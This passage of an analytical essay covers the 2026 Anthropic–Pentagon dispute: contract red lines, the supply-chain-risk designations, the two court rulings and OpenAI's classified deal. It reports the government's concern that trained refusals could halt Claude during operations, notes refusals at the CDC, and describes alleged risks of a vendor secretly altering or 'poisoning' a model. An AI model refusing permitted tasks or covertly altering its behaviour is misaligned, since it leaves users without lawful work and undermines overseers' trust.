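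On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, and he hoped the new wording would work because he was "running out of time". Two days earlier he had described Anthropic as a hostile party and an "unacceptable national security threat". The district court found the two documents hard to reconcile. Government lawyers argued that the continuing talks proved the Pentagon was not punishing Anthropic for its public statements. The government later told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract provided. Amodei's signature could not have removed that stated concern, so it does not fit another explanation of the talks, that officials were using the designation as leverage and would have lifted it once he signed.

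No agreement followed. An article dated the same day carried a memo Amodei had sent his staff on February 27, in which he called much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were telling the public "just straight up lies". It is unclear whether the leak ended the talks. The courts have since split over the designations. Lin struck down one in August, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1 in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's litigation database entry *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

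Anthropic therefore kept both red lines but lost the Pentagon, the customer they were written for. Once the Pentagon finishes replacing Claude, the restrictions will no longer limit anything the American military does.

### Anthropic's case for the two exceptions

Anthropic argues that language models are not yet reliable enough for lethal systems, where mistakes cannot be undone. It also argues that the developer has studied how its model fails more closely than the customer has, and so should withhold the model from this use until it is good enough.

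Hardly anyone disputes that the models are unreliable. The government itself told the district court that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which does not show that any of them is reliable enough to control a weapon. Unreliability alone is a weak argument for a contractual ban, because an official could fairly say that the department will not use Claude to control weapons if it fails the Pentagon's own tests. But Anthropic had less reason to rely on those tests after January, when Hegseth created a board that could waive them.

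A restriction based on a model's unreliability also loses its justification once the model is reliable, and somebody has to decide when that is. If Anthropic decides, it can keep the restriction as long as it wants, but if the Pentagon decides, the restriction adds little to the Pentagon's own rules. The two sides might have avoided this problem by agreeing on a test run by people neither of them employs.

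The surveillance argument is different because a more capable model makes the problem worse. Rules written when analysts had to read everything themselves protect people less once a model can do the reading, as with the location data that agencies buy from brokers.

The most direct implication is that Congress should update the law. Whether a company should fill the gap in the meantime is a separate question, which Anthropic answers partly on moral grounds. It told Reuters that it opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. In the San Francisco case, it argued that dropping its limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Michael therefore had some reason to doubt that he was getting only engineering advice. On surveillance especially, Amodei was asking the Pentagon to accept a value judgment that the law did not require it to share.

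### The Pentagon's objection to a supplier's veto

Michael's case rests on the premise that commanders must know in advance that a model will perform any lawful task they give it. Under a contractual restriction, the supplier will have its own view of whether a particular task is allowed, and might act on it by disabling the model or changing how it behaves. He believed Anthropic's conduct suggested that it would do so.

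Michael's main evidence for a veto was a negotiating session on December 4. In a sworn declaration, he stated that Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the red lines. Michael was right to find such an arrangement unworkable. If a swarm of drones were approaching an American base, a commander who wanted Claude to direct the defenses without a person approving every shot could not wait for a company to answer a call.

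But by his own account, Anthropic was offering to loosen a ban. Without the telephone call, the contract would have forbidden the use. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. The sensible fix was to write down the exceptions beforehand, such as one for defensive systems that leave no time for human approval, and the two men were still exchanging contract language three months later.

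Michael also cited an occasion when an unnamed Anthropic executive asked a supplier of operational support software about Claude's use in a live military operation. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the legality of the operation or its morality. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and Amodei told the department before the February orders that Anthropic did not object to it.

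The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives the episode more weight. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in the operation left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's own memorandum, in which he wrote that the existing terms "clearly permitted" the use. Officers would understandably dislike hearing that a supplier was asking questions while their people were in danger, but asking was one of the few ways Anthropic could check that a customer was keeping to the contract.

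The claim that Anthropic could act on its opinion was the weakest part of the government's case, since the company cannot access a model after it is deployed. In San Francisco, the government stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. Anthropic also pointed out that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms without objecting.

Trained refusals are a more serious concern. The D.C. Circuit majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail. But the same could happen with any vendor's model that refuses requests, and Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract, which has no effect on trained refusals.

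Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, makes a version of the argument that does not depend on sabotage. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he argues that a vendor able to withhold, alter or place conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it means no harm. This is true, and Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models does not fully remove the risk, because the company could still decline to supply the next model. But every important supplier that is free to stop selling poses the same risk. The usual remedies are to have a second supplier ready or to end the contract, and the Pentagon could have ended the contract without calling Anthropic a security risk.

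### Whether companies should set limits on war

Thayer's larger objection is that the terms of war belong to "those most accountable to the American people" and not to profit-seeking corporations. His colleague Leigh Ann O'Neill made the case more fully when the institute filed its brief supporting the government (O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*). O'Neill argues that a company cannot build world-changing technology, sell it to the military, market itself as indispensable, and then claim a right to decide when the country may use the technology for its own defense.

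Anthropic accepts that elected officials and their appointees decide how to fight. The disagreement is over whether a condition of sale amounts to a decision about war. Normally it does not; a manufacturer that sells the army trucks but refuses to make land mines has not prevented the army from laying mines. The comparison is weaker when the military already depends on one manufacturer, as it nearly did on Anthropic for classified work in early 2026. The objection to Anthropic's conditions therefore weakens with each vendor the Pentagon adds.

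O'Neill's point about becoming indispensable is less persuasive, because the Pentagon knew about both restrictions when it put Claude into its systems and later wanted to change the terms. Thayer grants that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. If Anthropic may refuse all sales to the military, it is hard to see why it could not refuse sales for two purposes and say so before anyone signs.

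Letting vendors set limits on military use also raises a problem of accountability. Voters cannot punish officials for classified uses they never hear about, but Amodei is no more accountable to voters, and Anthropic changed its own commitment on pausing development that same February. Vendors could also set limits that Anthropic's supporters would hate, such as refusing to let a model help defend a particular ally or imposing restrictions only on presidents they opposed. Anyone who thinks vendors should be free to set red lines has to accept those limits too, or explain which ones are legitimate.

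An "any lawful use" standard would not remove private judgment either, because every developer still decides what its model will refuse, how cautious it will be and what it will treat as a good answer. When a company puts its red lines in writing, the customer and the public can at least see what it has decided.

Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta backed Anthropic in the appeals court. The institute's brief was the only outside brief supporting the government. The former officials opposed the use of a security designation against an American company, a position compatible with thinking that Anthropic should have accepted the clause.

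The democratic objection gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy elsewhere and Congress a good reason to write the rules itself, but it is a much weaker justification for punishing a company that refuses. If the military cannot do without a supplier, the Defense Production Act is the more democratic way to compel that supplier, because Congress wrote the law to make unwilling companies supply the military and a court can review the order.

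## The two court rulings on Anthropic's exclusion

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, 2026, because Hegseth had used two statutes, and actions under them are challenged in different courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company in August, and the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled against it in September. The courts disagreed about how much the government had to prove, but they were also reviewing different actions. Lin reviewed Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's order to contractors and a designation covering national security systems, while the appeals court reviewed only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain.

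### The two statutes

Only the Pentagon can use the older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert the system to spy on, disrupt or degrade it. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which alternatives he considered and why they would not work. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The statute does not give the supplier a right to respond before being excluded.

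An exclusion under section 3252 covers products that go into national security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command and weapons, whether the supplier sells them directly or through a contractor. It does not cover equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally. The statute does not assign review to a particular court, so Anthropic sued in a federal district court under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions. The secretary can block some court review by limiting what he discloses about a decision. An early Lawfare analysis argued that Anthropic had several ways around that bar. But the government filed its whole record publicly, and Lin decided the case on the merits.

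Congress passed the newer statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, in 2018 as part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The head of any executive agency can use it. Its definition of supply chain risk is broader than the older statute's, with "any person" in place of "an adversary" and "manipulate" in place of "subvert". The law also covers information technology generally, including cloud services.

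The newer statute's standard procedure gives suppliers more protection. The agency's acquisition and information chiefs must jointly recommend an exclusion, and the supplier then has 30 days to respond before the agency head decides. But an agency head who finds an urgent national security interest can act first and give notice later, as Hegseth did. An exclusion covers one purchase or a class of purchases by that agency, which can also tell its contractors not to use the supplier as a subcontractor. Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that the supplier can petition only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of being notified.

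The change from "an adversary" to "any person" probably matters most here. It is hard to call an American company an adversary for openly arguing with the Pentagon, but "any person" plainly includes it. Still, both definitions begin with sabotage and malicious functions, so Anthropic could argue that "manipulate", which comes at the end of that list, must mean something similarly hostile.

### Free speech and due process in Lin's ruling

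Lin first blocked all three measures on March 26 with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a potential adversary in this way, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026). The injunction restored the situation as it stood on February 27, but the Pentagon could still lawfully stop using Claude and switch to other vendors.

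Lin issued a final judgment on August 27 without a trial because she found that the important facts were undisputed. Anthropic's main claim was that the government had punished it for its speech. The company had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Government lawyers argued that this was a contract dispute involving "no speech or expressive conduct". Lin disagreed because Anthropic had been discussing the proper limits on government use of AI, and speech on such a matter of public concern is protected even during contract talks.

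The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied mainly on officials' own words to determine motive. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memorandum that the company's risk level had risen in stages, partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth also announced the punishment on social media before the department had made the necessary findings. Judge Lin thought this made little sense except as a way to make an example of Anthropic.

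The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech. It argued that the result would have been the same if Anthropic had refused silently. Lin was unconvinced, because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone recording a supply chain concern, and Hegseth threatened a designation only after the dispute had reached the press.

This is probably the most disputable part of her ruling. On February 24, Hegseth demanded a contract term and attached the threat to that demand. Amodei made both the refusal and the public criticism in a single statement two days later, so the timing of the punishment cannot show which one provoked it. But the government had the burden of proof, and Michael had made that burden harder to meet by listing the press coverage as a separate reason.

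Courts give the government more freedom to respond to speech by its employees and contractors than to speech by the general public. Lin held that this more lenient test did not apply because barring a company from all federal work and telling private firms to shun it go far beyond managing a contract. She added that Anthropic would have won under that test too. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

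The government did not dispute that its actions would deter speech. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the court that the measures would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology. Trade associations said their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Lin did not identify anyone who had withheld a particular statement, though the legal test does not require that. Her evidence of lost business is more concrete. For example, one Anthropic partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its Food and Drug Administration work.

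For its due process claim, Anthropic had to show both damage to its reputation and the loss of a legal right. Lin found both, because the designation labeled Anthropic an adversary and the company lost the right to compete for federal work. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision, issued nine days earlier, in a case where the Chinese technology company Hesai challenged its Pentagon listing as a "Chinese military company". The appeals court held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai notice and a chance to respond, absent a specific need for urgency.

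Lin saw no such need in Anthropic's case. The Pentagon decides when to install a new Claude model, so it had time to discuss its fear about future models with the company. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. With notice, it could have explained that it has no access to deployed models. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company.

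### The designation and the order to contractors

Lin also held that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts and hacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its contract terms openly. Many defense technology vendors could slip an unwanted function into an update, and by the end of the case the government no longer argued that Anthropic's technology made this easier. That left only the government's distrust of Anthropic. Lin reasoned that if distrust were enough, the secretary could designate any supplier he found difficult, and the statute would hardly limit him.

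The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth wrote that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but neither the record nor his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed any. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He said that reorganizations in 2025 had given his office the job, but the department had not changed the regulation. Government lawyers called these errors harmless. Lin rejected that argument because the steps exist to make the secretary consider alternatives before he acts.

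A separate ground was that the decision was arbitrary, meaning the Pentagon had not given a genuine, reasoned explanation for it. Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation. The government's explanation later changed. On March 17 Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates, and by summer the government's lawyers were describing the threat as "model poisoning".

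The government had also kept working with the company. In April, Anthropic briefed agencies on Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and Amodei discussed collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun deploying Mythos. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which makes the reports especially awkward for the Pentagon. But using a model to find software flaws involves different risks from using it in combat, and some officials may have disagreed with Hegseth.

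The easiest part of the case was Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers conceded that he lacked the authority to issue it, and asked Lin to assume that he had not meant what he wrote. She refused because he had written the order without qualifications and never withdrawn it. The Pentagon could also have enforced it quietly by not renewing the contracts of firms that disobeyed. Law firms had already warned clients to reconsider their relationships with Anthropic.

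Lin ruled against Anthropic on some points. The company argued that Trump had no power at all to order agencies to stop using its products, but she held that it had not shown this, so a president may be able to give such an order for a lawful reason. Anthropic also claimed that individual agencies had imposed an unauthorized sanction by dropping Claude. It won that claim against nine agencies, including the Pentagon and the Treasury, but lost against five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because it had not shown that they had made final decisions. Four more defendants, including the Federal Reserve Board, had done nothing to carry out Trump's order and won on every claim.

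### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The appeals court was more cautious than Lin from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case, but it expedited the proceedings. The judges wrote that Anthropic would probably suffer "some degree of irreparable harm" and that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" about what counts as a supply chain risk and when urgency justifies the shorter procedure, as quoted in NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. They weighed the company's financial loss against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

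At the May 19 argument, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, asked whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). They also raised the unpredictability of a "black box" model. The third judge on the panel, Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, criticized Hegseth's decision.

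The panel split the same way on September 25. Katsas wrote for himself and Rao that the department "had ample support for its conclusion" that building Claude further into its systems posed a risk covered by the statute, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Under the 2018 law's deferential standard, the court asks whether the record as a whole substantially supports the agency's decision, even if the judges would have decided differently. The department's reasons came largely from Michael's memorandum, which Lin found thin.

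The ruling seems to allow an exclusion without proof that the supplier means any harm. In its request for rehearing, Anthropic argued that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic has an interest in making the rule sound extreme, but an industry group, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, also concluded that the court had widened the range of conduct that counts as a supply chain risk (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

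Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority took key parts of its reading from a dictionary, although Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The objection is fair because "manipulate" can mean anything from handling to tampering, and a dictionary doesn't show which of these Congress was worried about. The government's best answer is that Congress chose "any person" in 2018, eight years after it used "an adversary" in a law for the Pentagon. That choice supports applying the law to domestic companies that are not enemies of the United States, but it is weaker support for treating openly negotiated limits as manipulation.

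The D.C. Circuit majority also approved Hegseth's use of the urgent procedure and rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the Act or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job. The two rulings can both be right about the statutes, since the wording differs. They are harder to reconcile on free speech, because Hegseth signed both designations on the same day after the same dispute, and a retaliatory motive would taint both. The most plausible way to reconcile them is that the section 4713 exclusion was narrower than the measures before Lin and closer to an ordinary choice of supplier, where the government has more latitude.

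Henderson dissented. According to Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic fell within the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. That would have been a reason to uphold the exclusion, so the summary is probably missing the word "not".

### Whether Claude could fail during an operation

The courts gave quite different accounts of the danger to military users, partly because they considered different ways a model could fail. Lin concentrated on interference by Anthropic, which has no access to deployed models. Katsas was concerned that the model itself might refuse a task because of how Anthropic had trained it.

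Both accounts can be true, because a vendor with no access can still deliver a model that stops at a bad moment. Lin found no sign of malice or even negligence in the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control. That was decisive for her because section 3252 is about sabotage, but the vendor's motives would matter little to an officer whose model had just refused an order.

The remaining disagreement is about testing. Lin gave considerable weight to the Pentagon's own tests of each new Claude model, which the government did not show to be inadequate. The government's lawyers still worried about limits that Anthropic might not disclose, an issue that came up at the July hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026). They had a point, because testers cannot try every prompt and could easily miss a refusal that depends on an unusual combination of circumstances.

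Every language model has that problem, though, so it justifies excluding one vendor only if Anthropic was more likely than its rivals to hide a restriction. The evidence for that was thin: Anthropic's public insistence on two limits, and one executive's question about a live operation. Lin treated the question as minor, while Katsas thought it caused real uncertainty.

### The friend-of-the-court briefs

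Outsiders filed fifteen briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit and one for the government. Besides Panetta and the former military leaders, Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union and a group of former senior national security officials. The officials' lawyers included Harold Koh, a former chief legal adviser to the State Department.

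Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in their personal capacities, so it did not commit either company to Anthropic's position. Both companies compete with Anthropic and stood to gain from its exclusion, so the brief ran against their commercial interests. The employees also had their own interest in the case, since people who work on AI want to be able to criticize its military uses without putting their employer's contracts at risk.

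Free-speech groups supported Anthropic in both courts. The libertarian Cato Institute joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026). The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) argued that the government was using its buying power to control Anthropic's conduct outside the contract, and that section 4713, read this broadly, sets no real standard for an agency head to follow. The second argument is ambitious because courts very rarely strike down a law for delegating too much power.

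The Industry Trade Associations (2026) had a more practical concern because their members sell software to the government, some of which contains Claude or code that Claude helped write. In the San Francisco case, trade groups described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". These groups have a financial interest in weaker exclusion powers, but Lin's record supports the claim that contractors were confused.

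Thayer, who filed the brief for the government, responded to Lin's August ruling by conceding that national security cannot become "a phrase that ends judicial review". That leaves a fairly narrow disagreement over how much evidence of danger the Pentagon needs before it excludes a vendor.

### What remains in force

| Government action | Ruling | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's products | Lin held it retaliatory and barred agencies from carrying it out | Civilian agencies can buy Claude or lawfully choose something else |
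| Hegseth's ban on contractors' business with Anthropic | Lin held it unlawful | Contractors can deal with Anthropic outside their Pentagon work |
| Section 3252 designation | Lin held it unlawful | No effect unless a higher court restores it |
| Section 4713 exclusion | The D.C. Circuit upheld it | Claude stays out of Pentagon systems, including through contractors |

Anthropic's victory in San Francisco therefore did not get Claude back into the Pentagon, but it protected the rest of the company's business, which was worth far more than its Pentagon agreement. Lin refused to delay her order by even seven days, noting that the government had been under the March injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

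Contractors' position is less certain than the table suggests. In Lin's court, the Justice Department said that the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. A contractor could also use it under a general license to write software for a national security system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But those assurances concerned the designation that Lin later held unlawful, and the government may interpret the surviving one more broadly. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). A cautious contractor might drop them even where the law allows it to keep them.

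The outcomes of both cases could still change. On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the majority's decision conflicts with Supreme Court and circuit precedent and with Lin's ruling. It also argued that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The Hesai decision should help that argument, although section 4713 has an explicit exception for urgent cases.

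Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers one likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and a majority of the judges may not want to rehear this one. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20. Even if the court grants it, the exclusion will probably stay in place during the rehearing, since the judges refused in April to suspend it.

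Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the August order in San Francisco, but it is unclear whether it has. The government had already appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which paused that case until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit eventually agrees with Lin about retaliation, two appeals courts will have reached opposite conclusions about the same officials' conduct, making Supreme Court review more likely.

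### What a vendor can refuse, and the legal risk

Neither ruling requires a vendor to accept an "any lawful use" clause. If a vendor refuses, the Pentagon can buy from someone else. Lin said this repeatedly, and Anthropic never claimed a right to the Pentagon's business.

The larger risk is exclusion under section 4713, which also shuts a vendor out of other companies' Pentagon contracts. The department can impose it before hearing from the vendor if it claims urgency. Since only the D.C. Circuit reviews these exclusions, its September decision will govern every later challenge unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it. Lin's order binds only the parties to her case, though it may persuade other judges. Civilian agencies have the same power under section 4713 over their own purchases, so a vendor that refuses a similar clause from one of them could also be excluded.

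A government-wide ban or an order to private firms to stop dealing with the vendor would be much harder to defend. Section 3252 does not authorize an order to private firms, and section 4713 does not appear to either. But such an order can still do damage in the weeks before a court blocks it, and a company smaller than Anthropic might not survive those weeks or be able to pay for two lawsuits.

The rulings give a vendor little guidance on whether to criticize the Pentagon in public. Under Lin's reasoning, public criticism is protected and officials who punish it will lose in court. In the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic's speech claim failed even though Michael had cited its conduct in the press. A vendor that depends on military revenue has good reason to assume the D.C. Circuit's view will apply and to keep its objections private.

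Moving a limit from the contract into the model's training would not avoid the risk of exclusion. Katsas counted trained restrictions among the reasons to distrust Claude, and customers can inspect them less easily than a contract clause. Asking how the military uses a model is also risky, because an appeals court has treated one executive's question as support for an exclusion. The safest refusal is probably one that a vendor writes down before it signs anything, with the exceptions spelled out, although the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion even though the company had done most of this.

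## OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". That month the company removed the words "military and warfare" when it rewrote the policy, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported. Users still could not harm people or "develop or use weapons". OpenAI said it wanted a clearer policy and the freedom to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Its spokesperson would not say whether the remaining ban on harm covered all military use.

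When OpenAI won its first Pentagon contract in June 2025, every use had to comply with the company's usage policies, according to The Decoder. Eight months later, OpenAI agreed that the Pentagon could use its models "for all lawful purposes". Officials had little need to threaten the company, because Hegseth had just shown the possible consequences of refusing his terms, and Anthropic's classified work was about to become available to a vendor that accepted them.

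### The deal of February 27

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman publicly backed Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon on February 27, then announced OpenAI's own deal with the Pentagon hours later. The deal had taken only a few days to negotiate. OpenAI said it wanted to calm the dispute and had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic. OpenAI may have been sincere, but its deal also made Anthropic easier to replace.

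The next day, OpenAI published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. It also claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

This was puzzling because the Pentagon had just excluded Anthropic for insisting on two of the same limits. Tillipman attributes the different outcomes to who interprets the limits. Anthropic wanted explicit exceptions to lawful use, whereas OpenAI defined its limits using laws and Pentagon policies, which the Pentagon interprets.

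### Weapons and automated decisions

OpenAI's red line on weapons is broader than the contract wording it published. The contract bars the Pentagon from using the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no such rule applies, the clause does not prevent the model from directing the weapon. Directive 3000.09 allows the Pentagon to field some autonomous weapons after a senior review, so the contract seems to permit uses of the model that the red line rules out.

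OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans later told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines. Unpublished clauses may be stricter, but a company defending itself against heavy criticism would normally publish its best wording.

The contract also cites the January 25, 2023, version of the directive, under which autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must pass rigorous testing before deployment. OpenAI said such references hold the Pentagon to the weapons and surveillance rules "as they exist today", even if the government later changes them. Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security partnerships, wrote on X that "applicable law" was intended to mean the law at the time of signing.

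Howard and Versweyveld (2026), co-founders of the legal company Virgil, argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the published language does not freeze the law. Their best argument is that contracts that fix the law at a certain date normally do so in an explicit "freezing clause", and OpenAI published none. The sentence about testing describes what the directive requires but does not make it a contractual duty. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, called the language surrounding "all lawful use" mostly "window dressing", and Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed.

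They also argue, less convincingly, that the government cannot bind itself in this way. They cite a 1911 Supreme Court case in which a railroad stopped honoring a couple's lifetime passes after Congress banned free travel. That law made it illegal to keep the promise, but a looser weapons directive would not make it illegal for the Pentagon to keep a stricter promise about one company's product. In their other main case, *United States v. Winstar* (1996), Congress withdrew favorable accounting rules that regulators had promised to savings and loan companies. Congress was free to change the rules, but the companies won because the government was liable for breaking its promise. So a well-drafted clause could probably have held the Pentagon to the 2023 rules or made it pay for departing from them.

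Tillipman, writing in Washington Technology, leaves the question open because the answer depends on terms that OpenAI has not published. Even if OpenAI is right, it gained little on weapons, because the dated sentence concerns testing, while the limit on directing weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date. The issue took on practical importance in June, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

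The limit on automated decisions has the same weakness. The contract bars the model from taking over high-stakes decisions only if they "require approval by a human decisionmaker under the same authorities". A system that scores citizens would fall outside this clause if no rule required a person to approve the scores. The clause also narrows whenever the government drops a rule requiring human approval. Trump may have narrowed it in June by rescinding Biden's AI memorandum and its accompanying guidance.

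Restating the law in a contract still has some value. Tillipman points out that OpenAI generally could not sue over a violation of someone else's Fourth Amendment rights, but if it learned of the violation, it could claim a breach of its own agreement.

### The surveillance amendment

The original contract prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with" authorities such as the Fourth Amendment and Executive Order 12333. The digital rights group EFF asked what "unconstrained" meant, and according to whom. The phrase "private information" was also a problem because it arguably excluded location, browsing and financial data that the government buys from brokers.

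Purchased data had been central to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that near the end of the talks, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. This is only Anthropic's side of a private negotiation, but it matches Amodei's public concern that AI could exploit gaps in surveillance law.

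OpenAI's deal drew an immediate backlash. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. Altman then asked Michael to rework the contract, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. On March 2, OpenAI published an additional limit under which the Pentagon, "consistent with applicable laws", may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. A second sentence records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including by buying or using commercial data about them.

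The amendment is the part of the published wording most likely to forbid something the Pentagon considers lawful. The original wording probably allowed an office to identify phone owners from purchased location records, but that looks like deliberate tracking, which the amendment prohibits.

Tillipman reads "consistent with applicable laws" as leaving the interpretation to the Pentagon. Under that reading, the clause might prohibit only surveillance that is already illegal. But the reference to commercial data would have almost no effect, because the government thinks it may lawfully buy and analyze such data. Courts generally avoid reading a contract in a way that makes part of it pointless, so OpenAI has a decent argument that it obtained a real prohibition. Brian McGrail, senior counsel at the Center for AI Safety, told the San Antonio Observer that the amendment was "definitely a step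 in the right direction", though he wanted to see the whole contract.

*Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) argues that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a large gap in the agreement. Laperruque, a surveillance specialist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, explains that agencies buying bulk data treat Americans' records as incidental. For example, US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one percent of those users were Americans, the command obtained records on nearly a million Americans and could still say it had not deliberately tracked any.

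The government has also long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting information, not searching what it already holds. The amendment's reference to the "use" of commercial data strengthens OpenAI's position on this point, but the published text does not define "tracking" or "monitoring".

OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement. This exclusion is easier to apply than the surveillance clause because it depends on who the user is, not on how an official describes the purpose. Laperruque asks whether intelligence staff could still use the model while serving on a joint task force, or have another office run their requests. Special Operations Command is not an intelligence agency, so the exclusion would not stop it from analyzing the prayer app's data.

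It is unclear when, or whether, the two sides signed the amendment. Axios reported that they had not formally signed it when OpenAI announced it, and the contract The Intercept obtained dates from February 27. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". But the language also showed that the Pentagon could accept a written limit on domestic surveillance from a private company, at least if the limit covered only deliberate acts.

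### Cloud hosting, filters and cleared engineers

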